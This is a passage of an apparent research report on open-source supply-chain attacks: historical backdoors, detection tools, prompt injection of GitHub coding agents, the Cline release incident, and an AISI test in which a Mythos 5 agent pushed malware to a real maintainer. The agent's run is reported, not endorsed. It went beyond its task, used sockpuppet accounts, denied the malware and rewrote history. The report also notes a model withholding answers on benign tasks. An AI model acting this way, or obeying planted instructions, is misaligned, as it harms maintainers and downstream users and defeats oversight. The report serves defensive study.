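More careful programming could have avoided both symptoms. A newer decryption function, for example, would not have triggered the warning. So how long these attacks lasted depended as much on the attackers' mistakes as on anyone's vigilance. *The XZ-factor*, an article by the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), likewise attributes the xz discovery to chance.

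Wide use does make such luck more likely. Snyk lists another user, NewEraCracker, who reported a problem to both event-stream and nodemon on 19 November, the day before Sparling identified the attack. But explaining the symptoms took much longer than noticing them. Event-stream's users had the warning for 22 days before anyone publicly suspected an attack, and Red Hat's users had seen xz's memory errors for 24 days when Freund reported the backdoor. The xz attacker used that time to publish a version that fixed the errors.

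Even so, both attacks ended sooner than most. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) covers 174 malicious packages that attackers published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) between 2015 and 2019. Packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, but a minority of very long-lived packages raised that average, and the median was 67 days. The longest-lived was a version of rpc-websocket, an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over, which went unreported for 1,216 days.

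### Attacks missing from the record

These durations come only from attacks that somebody found, so the average excludes malicious packages that are still undiscovered, however long they have been available.

Some successful attacks may also have been recorded as accidental bugs. Ohm and colleagues point out that malicious code and an honest mistake can look identical and differ only in the author's intention. If a stranger had planted a use-after-free in the kernel, whoever found it years later would probably have fixed it as an ordinary bug. Such an attack could have taken very little effort, and nobody would know to include it in a study like this one.

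Reports of failed attempts are scarce too, because a maintainer who ignores a suspicious offer of help has little reason to announce it. Publicity about xz prompted some reports. On 15 April 2024, about two weeks after the backdoor became public, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation warned of a "Failed Credible Takeover Attempt", according to a roundup on the security mailing list run by Openwall (2024). Without records of failures, it is impossible to say what share of maintainers would accept such an offer. Tarr accepted the only one he had received, but one case is too few to estimate a rate.

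Even attacks that are discovered are often poorly documented. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, because registries usually delete such packages. When an attacker had infected an existing package, the researchers mostly couldn't tell how the attacker had done it. The four cases in the table are unusual because so much of the evidence was public, including emails, commits and the maintainers' own accounts.

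The hypocrite-commits study probably understates what a real attack would cost, because Wu and Lu's week of work covers only disguise and review.

Four cases would be too few to establish a rate even if they were a random sample. If half of all such attacks avoided review, about 31% of random samples of four would still include at least three that did. The cases can show that an attack was possible with a certain amount of effort, but not how much effort attacks usually take.

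### How common each route is

Most known attackers publish their own package instead of trying to get into somebody else's project. In the data of Ohm and colleagues, 61% of malicious packages relied on typosquatting, which means giving a package a name similar to a popular one, such as "dajngo" for "django", so that people who mistype the name install the attacker's package. The attacker needs no access to the real project and no trust from its maintainers, and nobody reviews the code. Infecting an existing package was the second most common method.

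The 61% is a share of packages, not attackers. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of the 174 packages contained malicious code similar to another package's in the collection or were linked to one as a dependency. They sorted these into 21 clusters. If each cluster came from one attacker, at most 38 attackers produced the collection, counting one for each of the 17 packages outside the clusters. The largest cluster had 36 packages. Its publisher uploaded 11 within 15 minutes in July 2017 and the other 25 within half an hour about two weeks later. One person can publish dozens of packages with misspelled names in an afternoon, so these attacks dominate any count of packages.

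More recent figures are much higher. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) counted 38 reports of deliberately malicious code in 2018 and 2,168 in 2024, though some of the increase may be because more people were looking. npm and PyPI accounted for 99% of the reports. Typosquatting was again among the main techniques, along with dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's private one so that the company's tools download it instead. Counts like these include very few reports about software such as xz or the kernel, which people don't get through npm or PyPI.

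Ladisa and colleagues drew on 183 scientific works, along with incident reports and blog posts, to arrange 107 ways of attacking open-source software in a tree with three main branches: publishing a new malicious package, imitating the name of a real one, and subverting a real project. All four cases belong on the third branch, which is by far the largest because a project has so many parts to attack. Its size doesn't show how often attackers use it. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) presents an interactive version of the tree that others can extend.

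How such a scheme classifies a case also depends on which event counts as the start of the attack. CNCF classes event-stream as an attack by a malicious maintainer. Ladisa and colleagues exclude insiders and assume that every attacker starts without special access, so they treat becoming a maintainer as a step in the attack. Their approach makes more sense for measuring effort, since right9ctrl had to become a maintainer before misusing that access.

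### How many projects depend on one person

Attacks like those on event-stream and xz are easiest where one person decides everything, and many projects are run that way. Open Source Security (2025) looked at about 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month and found that around half had a single maintainer. The proportion was similar at other levels of popularity, except among the ten packages with over a billion downloads, where only one had a single maintainer.

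*Weekend at Bernie's* (2026) examined whether anyone would respond to a problem in 5,874 repositories behind the most heavily used packages in 16 package systems. It classed 48.8% as active and 20.2% as dormant, meaning they had little development but somebody with write access had done something in the past year. Another 12.1% were dead, either because the owner had archived the repository or because nobody with write access had responded to reports or proposed changes. The remaining 18.9% could not be classified because they had received no reports or proposed changes. In the dead and dormant repositories, 1,414 packages each had only one account that could publish new versions.

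A dormant project is probably a better target than a dead one for an attacker who emails the owner offering help. Tarr had released nothing for two years, but he still answered his messages. The owner of a dead project won't reply, so an attacker would need the owner's password or a registry willing to reassign the project's name. In 156 of the dormant repositories, only one person with write access had done anything all year, and that person might welcome the offer.

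The event-stream attacker could choose among Copay's roughly 2,700 dependencies. The xz attacker wanted code inside the OpenSSH server and had far fewer projects to choose from, which may be why they were willing to wait so long.

Counting maintainers is a poor way to find the projects most at risk, however. In 2015 a Linux Foundation programme ranked 428 open-source projects by risk. *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026) reports that xz scored 6 out of 13 and came 254th, even though a reviewer had written beside it, "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious." The formula gave up to five points to projects with no contributors in the past year, and xz officially had five contributors. Jia Tan's arrival would have made xz look even healthier.

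The opposite mistake is also possible. When NCSC-NL tried similar measures on 241 projects used in building Linux systems, a VMware product appeared to depend on one person, though the company probably has a whole team working on it and publishes their changes through one GitHub account.

### What an automated check could have caught

Lily, the tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, looks for backdoors during fuzzing. For each input, it records which types of system call the program makes. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of calls that meets two conditions:

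- The new version of the program doesn't produce that combination for any of the ordinary inputs saved from earlier fuzzing.
- The old version doesn't produce it for the same input.

In the compromised vsFTPd, for example, the ":)" login opens a network connection and starts a command shell. No ordinary username triggers this, and the previous version didn't do it. Lily's report on that release listed seven of the 1,407 lines of differences for a person to read.

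The tool is practical because it reports only what is both new and unusual. When Kokkonis and colleagues had it report everything new, it raised false alarms on 10% of runs with safe commits and 58% of runs with safe releases. When it reported everything unusual, the rates were 14% and 20%. Requiring both conditions cut them to 0.2% and 4.3%.

The tests covered 432 safe and 13 backdoored commits, and 50 safe and 50 backdoored releases, with 20 ten-minute runs on each. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of the runs on backdoored commits and 83% of those on backdoored releases. The rate was lower for releases partly because older versions of some programs had less developed fuzzing tests. Only three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks, and the other ten were artificial. The backdoored releases used the same 13.

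Backdoors are so rare that even with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, nearly all of Lily's alarms would be false. If one commit in 100,000 contained a backdoor, a project would get about 200 false alarms for each real one. That might still be acceptable, because the reports in the tests averaged no more than a dozen lines and a maintainer could check one quickly.

Kokkonis and colleagues think Lily could have prevented the PHP attack and two others, in which attackers put backdoored releases of the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd on the projects' download sites. The evidence is strongest for vsFTPd, which Lily caught every time. It caught the PHP commit in 16 of 20 runs. It found the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80 runs on releases, which is how that attack was delivered.

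The "[skip-ci]" tag on the first PHP commit might also have stopped Lily from running if Lily had been part of PHP's own CI. Kokkonis and colleagues recognise that maintainers can often bypass CI this way, and suggest having the site that hosts the code run Lily independently.

xz was not among the 13 test programs, and Lily would probably have missed its backdoor. The fuzzer has to trigger a backdoor before Lily can observe anything unusual, and it has practically no chance of producing a command that matches the xz attacker's private key. Kokkonis and colleagues themselves give xz as an example of how to defeat fuzzing. They add that code which the fuzzer never reaches can attract attention, because fuzzing services report which parts of a program remain untested. But that would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because an ordinary build of the library didn't contain it.

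The event-stream code would have been difficult for similar reasons, since it did nothing harmful outside Copay. The kernel patches were a different problem, because a use-after-free is a memory error that doesn't make a program do anything new until someone exploits it. PHP is the only one of the four cases that suits Lily, and PHP's developers found that backdoor themselves within hours.

An attacker who knew about Lily could also try to evade it by adding the backdoor's trigger before the harmful part. The fuzzer might then save inputs containing the trigger as ordinary ones. When Kokkonis and colleagues simulated this with 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored the original detection rates but increased false alarms to 3% for commits and 18% for releases.

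Other researchers have tried monitoring contributors instead of code. Nealon analysed public GitHub records and found unusual behaviour by the Jia Tan account in other projects, but already knew which account to examine. A system that Ganz and colleagues built in 2023 searches a project's history for odd activity without being told where to look. Kokkonis and colleagues report that it detected 15 of 19 attacks, with a false-alarm rate of nearly 11%, though they couldn't get it to run themselves.

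## How does a hijacked agent get a malicious change committed, and how often does it happen?

The event-stream and xz attackers became maintainers, and the PHP attacker logged in as two existing maintainers. An attacker who hijacks a project's coding agent doesn't need to do either, because the agent already has its own permissions. The attacker has to put instructions where the agent will read them, and the agent has to follow them. People have tried this on GitHub dozens of times since October 2025. Most attempts had no known result, but one led to an unauthorised release of Cline, a popular coding agent, in February 2026.

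### From an issue to a commit

Kings_Herald is a small game bot on the chat service Discord. Players can ask for new features, which the bot files as issues (GitHub's term for bug reports and requests) in the game's repository. The owner has a coding agent implement them.

On 10 September 2026 the bot filed a request for a new command. Nakibly and Babo, who found the request while searching GitHub for hidden text, report that it contained instructions for the agent in a hidden HTML comment. The agent was to make the game give the requester a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review. The comment also included a suggestion to encode the requester's name so that nobody would recognise it in the code.

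The player didn't need to know how to program. If the attack had worked, the agent would have treated the hidden sentences as part of the request, included the award in the command it wrote, and committed the code or opened a pull request. An owner who checked the new code against the issue on GitHub would have found the command they expected, plus a line or two not explained by the visible request.

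The issue was still online on 10 November, and Nakibly and Babo don't report any commit that carried out the request. The prize was only points in a game that nobody had starred on GitHub. But someone could similarly ask an agent working on login software to add a hidden password.

Some attackers hijack an agent to get a credential they can use themselves, such as its GitHub token, rather than to change code. Others want the agent to give a false answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) distinguishes cases where the agent does the damage with its own tools from cases where a later script acts on what the agent wrote. Someone tried the second approach on a Microsoft project in July 2026, using a hidden note in a new issue to tell the agent that sorts issues to report that this issue had passed its checks. If a script uses that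 answer to decide what to let through, the attacker doesn't need to make the agent run a command.

### A genuine commit from a genuine account

The Kings_Herald player needed only a feature request, not a handover or a stolen password. A hijacked agent uses its user's credentials, so the attacker doesn't have to forge a name on the commit, and any signature on it is valid. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the monitoring company Datadog requires signed commits from both people and bots. A malicious commit from a hijacked agent with a signing key would satisfy that rule.

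The commit history would identify the account that made the change, but not the attacker. To find the attacker, an investigator would have to work out what the agent had read. The attacker's text may still be in a public issue, along with the name of the account that posted it, so hijacking an agent can still leave evidence.

### What the agent is allowed to do

How much an attacker gains depends on the agent's permissions.

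| The agent can | What a hijacker can get | What remains in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project, label issues and comment | False labels and reports, and any secrets the agent can see | The agent can't change the code |
| Propose changes | A harmful pull request from the project's own agent | Someone else has to merge it |
| Merge changes or commit directly | Harmful code in the project | A release has to include it |
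| Reach publishing secrets | A malicious release, even without a commit | Any approval that the package registry requires |

An agent's stated permissions can be misleading. Cline's agent had read-only access to the code, but it could also run commands on a machine that shared stored files with the release process, which gave an attacker a way into that process.

A CI job can also have less power than its permissions suggest. In February 2026 an attacker exploited an ordinary scripting mistake, not an agent, to run commands in a Datadog CI job that had write permission to the repository. The attacker pushed a harmless commit to a separate branch. Datadog's rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch and prevented automated jobs from creating or approving one. Those rules would also have applied to a hijacked agent in that job.

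Nakibly and Babo recommend letting an agent that labels issues only read issues and add labels, without a token that can change code. They also recommend keeping secrets out of any job that a stranger's issue can start. They suggest removing hidden text written by outsiders before an agent reads it, but keeping text from the project's own members and bots. That exception could have let the Kings_Herald request through, because the project's own bot filed it on the player's behalf.

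### How often people try it

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments dated August 2025 to September 2026. Their software picked out hidden comments, two AI models narrowed these down, and people checked the 5,251 that remained after text copied from projects' own templates was removed. They found 43 attacks, 39 in issues and four in pull requests.

In 19 of the 43 attacks, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets. In another 16, the attacker tried to get the agent to do something else for them, and in the remaining eight, they tried to make it give a false verdict. In 24 attacks, the attacker addressed a particular agent belonging to the project's maintainers, and 17 of those agents sorted incoming issues. The other 19 attacks targeted any agent that read them.

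One account distorts these proportions. On 9 June 2026, it filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. It instructed any agent working on the issue to follow the account and star its projects, which makes them look popular. Of the other 32 attacks, 24 (75%) targeted a specific agent and 19 (59%) were attempts to obtain secrets. Kings_Herald is the only example Nakibly and Babo describe in which someone asked for a backdoor in a project's code. Most attackers apparently preferred to steal a credential, perhaps because they could then act without persuading the agent again.

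The overall rate of one attack per 3.3 million items is a poor guide to the risk for any particular project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Four attacks between March and August 2026 targeted Gemini CLI, a coding agent that Google develops in public. Nine of the 43 attacks referred to the target agent's real tools or the exact fields in its output, so those attackers had evidently read the project's configuration first.

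The attackers mostly didn't use new accounts either. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted the attack. Some authors were probably researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to prove an injection worked, though a real thief could use the same services.

When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks still had their hidden text intact. One had been edited and eight were gone, seven of them because the account that had asked for stars had deleted its own repositories. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

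The census counts only hidden text, so it excludes the attack on Cline, which was in an issue's visible title. It also excludes instructions in code, commit messages and the files that tell agents how to work on a project. Its coverage of comments was limited because Nakibly and Babo took them from a public archive that by August 2026 held only about 2% of new issues. The models that narrowed down the candidates may also have discarded some attacks. The 43 are therefore a minimum for attempts, although some were probably tests.

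Projects also hide instructions for legitimate reasons, such as stopping two of their own agents from taking the same task. The search found 1,519 of these messages, and their rate rose fivefold between June and September 2026. Forty-seven of the messages recorded an approval or a skipped check, and anyone able to comment on the project could type the same words. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real messages, but they didn't test whether the agents or scripts that read such messages checked who had posted them.

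### Whether the agent obeys

An attacker also has to get the model to follow the malicious instructions, an obstacle that did not exist in the four historical cases. The PHP server accepted any commit from someone with the right password, whereas a language model may detect a suspicious command in a bug report and ignore it.

To measure this resistance, Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five models. Each model received a short description of its job, the full text of the issue or pull request, and four imitation tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded which tools each model tried to use, then repeated the test without the hidden text to exclude actions the model would have taken anyway.

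Four of the five models never complied. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model from OpenAI, complied in eight of 43 cases (19%). Seven of those eight cases targeted agents that sort issues. A project might well choose a small model for that job because the agent runs on every new report. Luna never complied when the hidden text was removed.

Resisting the attack sometimes stopped the legitimate work too. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and in six it still returned none after the researchers removed the hidden text. An attacker could exploit this to keep an agent from handling certain reports.

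The test detects some attacks better than others because each model gave only one response. That is enough to apply a label or run a command, but an agent asked to build a feature would normally start by reading the existing code. None of the models complied with the Kings_Herald request, but the test would probably have ended before any of them wrote the new command. The imitation job descriptions may also have differed from the real ones in ways that made the agents easier or harder to hijack.

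Some evidence also comes from real agents. The software company Fleet hides a request in its pull request template, asking any AI agent that fills it in to name its tool and model. In the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined, the agent had named both. Because the request was harmless, an agent that follows it might still refuse to reveal a password.

#### Tests on live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on GitHub itself. Its software creates a temporary repository, sets up an automated agent there, sends the agent an issue or pull request containing an injection, and checks what happened. The paper tested eleven attacks, five times each, on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

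The outcome depended heavily on where the attacker's instructions were. When they were in the text of an issue or pull request, three of the nine models were vulnerable to at least one attack, not counting an attack that only increased the project's AI bill. Many agents also look for an instruction file, in which a project's owners explain how to work on the code. An outsider's pull request can contain a new version of that file, and the workflows in the study loaded it before anyone had accepted the change. Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to at least one of the two attacks that used this file.

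A model that ignores instructions in a stranger's comment may still follow instructions that appear to come from its owner. Nakibly and Babo's replay did not cover instruction files, so it doesn't show how the four resistant models would respond to one.

Isbarov and colleagues also compared their results with three simulators that use imitation tools. Of the 14 attacks in the comparison that worked on GitHub, the best simulator missed ten and the other two missed all 14. The simulators lacked details of the real machines, such as a login token left in a file where the agent could find it. So a model that obeys an instruction in a simulation may achieve nothing in practice, or may do more damage than the simulation shows.

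The GitHub tests tried each attack only five times, and the researchers calculated that an attack that failed every time could still have a 43% chance of working on each attempt. They had also told the providers about the flaws, so some may no longer exist. The tests covered only agents that run automatically. If a maintainer has to approve each run, refusing approval blocks the attack, but the project loses the agent's automatic help with that contribution.

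According to the same study, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action in September 2026, and a few thousand more referred to the equivalents from OpenAI and Google. These counts show how widely projects use such agents, but not how many projects let strangers trigger them or give them dangerous permissions.

Some protections have few drawbacks. Changing one setting so that the job didn't leave its GitHub token on disk blocked three of the nine attacks in the test without affecting any of the five ordinary tasks. Also restricting the agent's tools and removing instruction files from the pull request left only two attacks working, but one ordinary task then failed. Refusing to run the agent on pull requests from unknown contributors stopped all nine attacks, but those contributors no longer got an automated review.

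#### Practising in private

An attacker can try to hijack an agent many times. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that someone with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 at least once. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% after ten attempts. Newer models may be harder to hijack, but a low success rate per attempt is not much protection if failure has no consequences for the attacker.

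An attacker can practise on a copy of the agent, which avoids repeated attempts on the live project that would leave strange issues for maintainers to notice. An open-source project often publishes its agent's instructions and settings, and anyone can copy them into their own repository and pay for access to the same model. Wu and Lu had no comparable way to test their patches on kernel maintainers in private.

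### What hijacked agents have actually done

Investigators have traced only one of the unauthorised releases described below to a hijacked agent, and no hijacked agent is known to have committed harmful code to a project's main branch in any of the cases. The agent usually gave the attacker initial access, and the attacker used older techniques for the rest of the attack.

#### Cline, February 2026

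Developers install Cline through npm or as an extension to their code editor. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent based on Claude to sort new issues. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone on GitHub could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands, although the job that ran it officially had permission only to read the code and write to issues.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness later that month and described it in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan. The agent's instructions included the title of each issue, so a title that looked like an error message could get the agent to install an attacker's package, which could then run any code on the machine handling the job. This worked every time in Khan's tests on a copy of the project.

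The agent's part ended there. The next step relied on a cache, files that GitHub stores to make later jobs run faster. The issue-sorting job shared its cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. By putting altered files in the cache, an attacker could run code in the publishing job and steal its tokens. The attacker could then use those tokens to publish ordinary releases as well as test versions.

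Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company, but got no useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. Someone else had already used the method. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an account called glthub-actions, with a lower-case L in place of the first "i". On 28 January the account copied Cline's repository and, 12 minutes later, opened an issue with an injected title. Within about five minutes it had closed the issue and changed the title to "user error", but a public archive kept the original wording.

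The attacker had saved time by copying Khan, whose tests were visible in a public repository. Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but does not call it certain. On 10 February, someone emailed him anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on to the company.

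Cline replied that it had cancelled all its publishing tokens, but staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the user hadn't asked for. Reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* show that the version stayed available for about eight hours, even though StepSecurity's monitoring system had flagged it within 14 minutes.

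Users downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). That fits the program's usual traffic of around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. Probably fewer than 4,000 machines were affected, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, because the same account had tested another company's repository the day before and the added software wasn't malicious. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same token to publish malicious software.

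The hijacked agent gave the attacker a position inside the project, which Jia Tan had spent 14 months gaining and right9ctrl had gained with a persuasive email. The agent didn't publish anything itself. The attacker still needed the shared cache, a token with more permissions than the nightly job required, and Cline's mistake in cancelling that token. The altered version went straight to npm, so the attacker didn't have to get a change past a reviewer.

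#### Codex and Claude Code: demonstrations by researchers

OpenAI's Codex had a similar weakness. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how they started from an agent that labels issues and gained control of the process that publishes Codex on npm. The injection let them run code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the agent. They then escaped the sandbox, took secrets from the machine's memory and tampered with the cache. They didn't release a malicious version, and OpenAI allowed them to publish their write-up.

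As in the Cline case, the agent was the entry point, and stolen credentials made publishing possible. The researchers work for Depi, which sells tools for finding such weaknesses, but others had already attacked the same target. Nakibly and Babo's census includes two attacks from April 2026 on issue-sorting agents in the Codex repository, and GPT-5.6 Luna complied with both in the replay.

Projects use the Claude Code action to run Claude on GitHub. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, one issue could have given an attacker a way to poison every project that used the action. A flaw in the action would have been more valuable to an attacker than one in a single project's settings.

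#### hackerbot-claw: an attacking agent that failed to hijack others

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked several well-known projects. It described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. If that is true, it was an agent run by an attacker. It also tried to hijack other projects' agents but failed.

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reports that the attacker sent two pull requests with altered instruction files to a project called ambient-code. The first contained instructions for the project's AI reviewer to change a file, commit the result and post a false approval. The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised both injections and warned the maintainers. Even if it had obeyed, it couldn't have made the commit, because the job it ran in allowed only a few commands for reading and commenting.

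The account also opened two issues at Datadog, asking an agent to relabel every open issue and to edit the list of people responsible for the code. Claude ignored both requests. Datadog says even a successful injection could not have exposed sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

The attacks that worked exploited ordinary mistakes in CI scripts. The most damaging one was against Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker stole a token from one of its automated jobs, then used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to an extension marketplace. The attacker did not hijack an agent, and did more damage with the stolen token alone than anyone did in the Cline case.

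#### Attacks on developers' own machines

Attackers can also target a developer's agent. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes an instruction file that the security company Forever found in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. The file contained instructions for Codex to change its settings and install a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the package before installation. When the company recreated the attack in an isolated environment, Codex ran the program named in the file more than 90% of the time.

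That rate is far higher than the one in Nakibly and Babo's replay, which fits the GitInject finding that agents are more likely to obey an instruction file than a stranger's message. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder qualifies if the user has worked there before. An agent on a developer's computer may be able to commit under the developer's name, so such an attack could reach any project the developer can write to.

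In the same month, an attacker put a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension on the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. It was available for about 11 hours on 29 October and affected at most 5,000 users. It appeared under Anthropic's verified account, but an Anthropic employee said the company had neither built nor published it. By 2 November, neither Anthropic nor Cursor had explained how the attacker got publishing access, so there is no basis for counting the incident as a case of a hijacked agent.

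## Can AI agents do the patient social work that the xz attacker did?

An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't have to earn a maintainer's trust. An attacker could instead run their own agent to earn that trust the way Jia Tan did, but this would save effort only if agents can win people over.

In July 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing went beyond its task and tried to get a real maintainer to accept malware. This is the closest thing to a trial of whether AI agents can do the xz attacker's social work, though no human attacker planned it.

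### A bug fix with malware inside

AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested agents on two simulated company networks, where each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made a total of 122 attempts. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected customers, took 17 of those actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

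The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against treating 17 and 2 as rates, because AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions. Comparing the share of runs affected is a little better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs out of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But some runs had faulty instructions, which may have affected one model more than the other. Only one of the 122 runs included a sustained attempt to win over a maintainer.

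In that run, the agent failed to get into the simulated network and began searching the internet for terms connected with it. Coincidental matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the network would download one developer's software, myNetwork, and that a compromised version would therefore let the agent in. If the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have infected the computers of people working on the project and of anyone who later downloaded its installers.

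The agent researched both developers and used the project's commit history to estimate when the maintainer would be online. It then opened a pull request containing a working bug fix and a hidden program that downloads more malicious code. Wu and Lu had also used small fixes as cover, but their planted flaws looked like honest mistakes, and a hidden downloader is much harder to explain that way once someone finds it.

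The agent also sent the developers messages under false names, and it hid instructions in an issue to try to hijack other coding agents. In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding counts five file transfers from invented senders. Two carried malicious code, and the others urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

When another GitHub user warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, the agent denied it. It replaced the malicious code with a different version, rewrote its branch's history to remove the evidence, and called the original code an accidental leftover from private testing. The agent then used a second account to pose as a user of the software and say that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, it thanked the second for its "independent verification". Willison (2026) reproduces a summary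 of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes between posts so that they would not look coordinated.

The agent's campaign against myNetwork must have been shorter than the 34 hours that The Hacker News reported it spent trying to get the malware merged. Gooding's summary of AISI's technical report gives 34.5 hours as the length of the whole run, and the timeline that Willison describes covers the same period. The run also included the agent's attempts to solve the challenge properly and its search for a target.

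### The student who tested the code

A bystander identified the malicious code first, although AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters reporting, names the bystander as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware, then argued with two accounts that said he was mistaken.

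Demir did not know that both accounts belonged to an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The test briefly gave the agent control of the environment, but the agent got no further and obtained no credentials. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

The second account took the agent almost no effort to create, and it helped make a correct and technically capable reviewer less sure of himself. In the xz case, it is unclear whether the complaints from Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens changed Collin's mind, but here there is direct testimony that false accounts had some effect, though not enough to succeed.

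The attempt might have succeeded if Demir had not looked at the pull request, or had backed down when the second account disagreed with him, though the maintainer might have found the malware without him. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### How much the test conditions explain

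AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had commonly tested the models this way to measure the most they could do. Because the agents had been given internet access, they didn't break out of their test environment to reach GitHub. AISI says these configurations are not commercially available and that it has seen no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

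The agents' instructions were also faulty in some runs. According to SC Media, agents working on the harder of the two networks received the instructions for the easier one, so the two most serious Mythos 5 runs began with a statement that the intended way into the network was off limits. AISI thinks a task that seems impossible may push a model towards more transgressive solutions. That can't be the full explanation, because agents in some other runs went beyond their task even with the correct instructions.

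AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people either. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier concluded from the published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. A commenter on his post quotes a line from the prompt, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", which makes the agent's persistence less surprising.

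What the agent believed is harder to establish. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was more likely than not "genuinely real". But the agent also seems to have treated the two developers as characters in the exercise. AISI described its early evidence on this as mixed.

A later experiment, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined how much this belief mattered. When a long-running agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet was real. They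 then let Mythos 5 continue, with another AI system imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only three of 25 samples (12%). That partly supports Schneier, since the explicit prohibition prevented far more attacks than information about who the maintainer was, though it didn't prevent all of them.

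Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, because its mistakes about the maintainer all favoured carrying on. For example, it took the repository's instruction file for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human developers have such a file because they use a coding agent.

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether other models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge in 60% of samples, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. Anthropic's later models tried this much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise the challenge as a test of their behaviour, which may be why they refrained. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its samples the model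 stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

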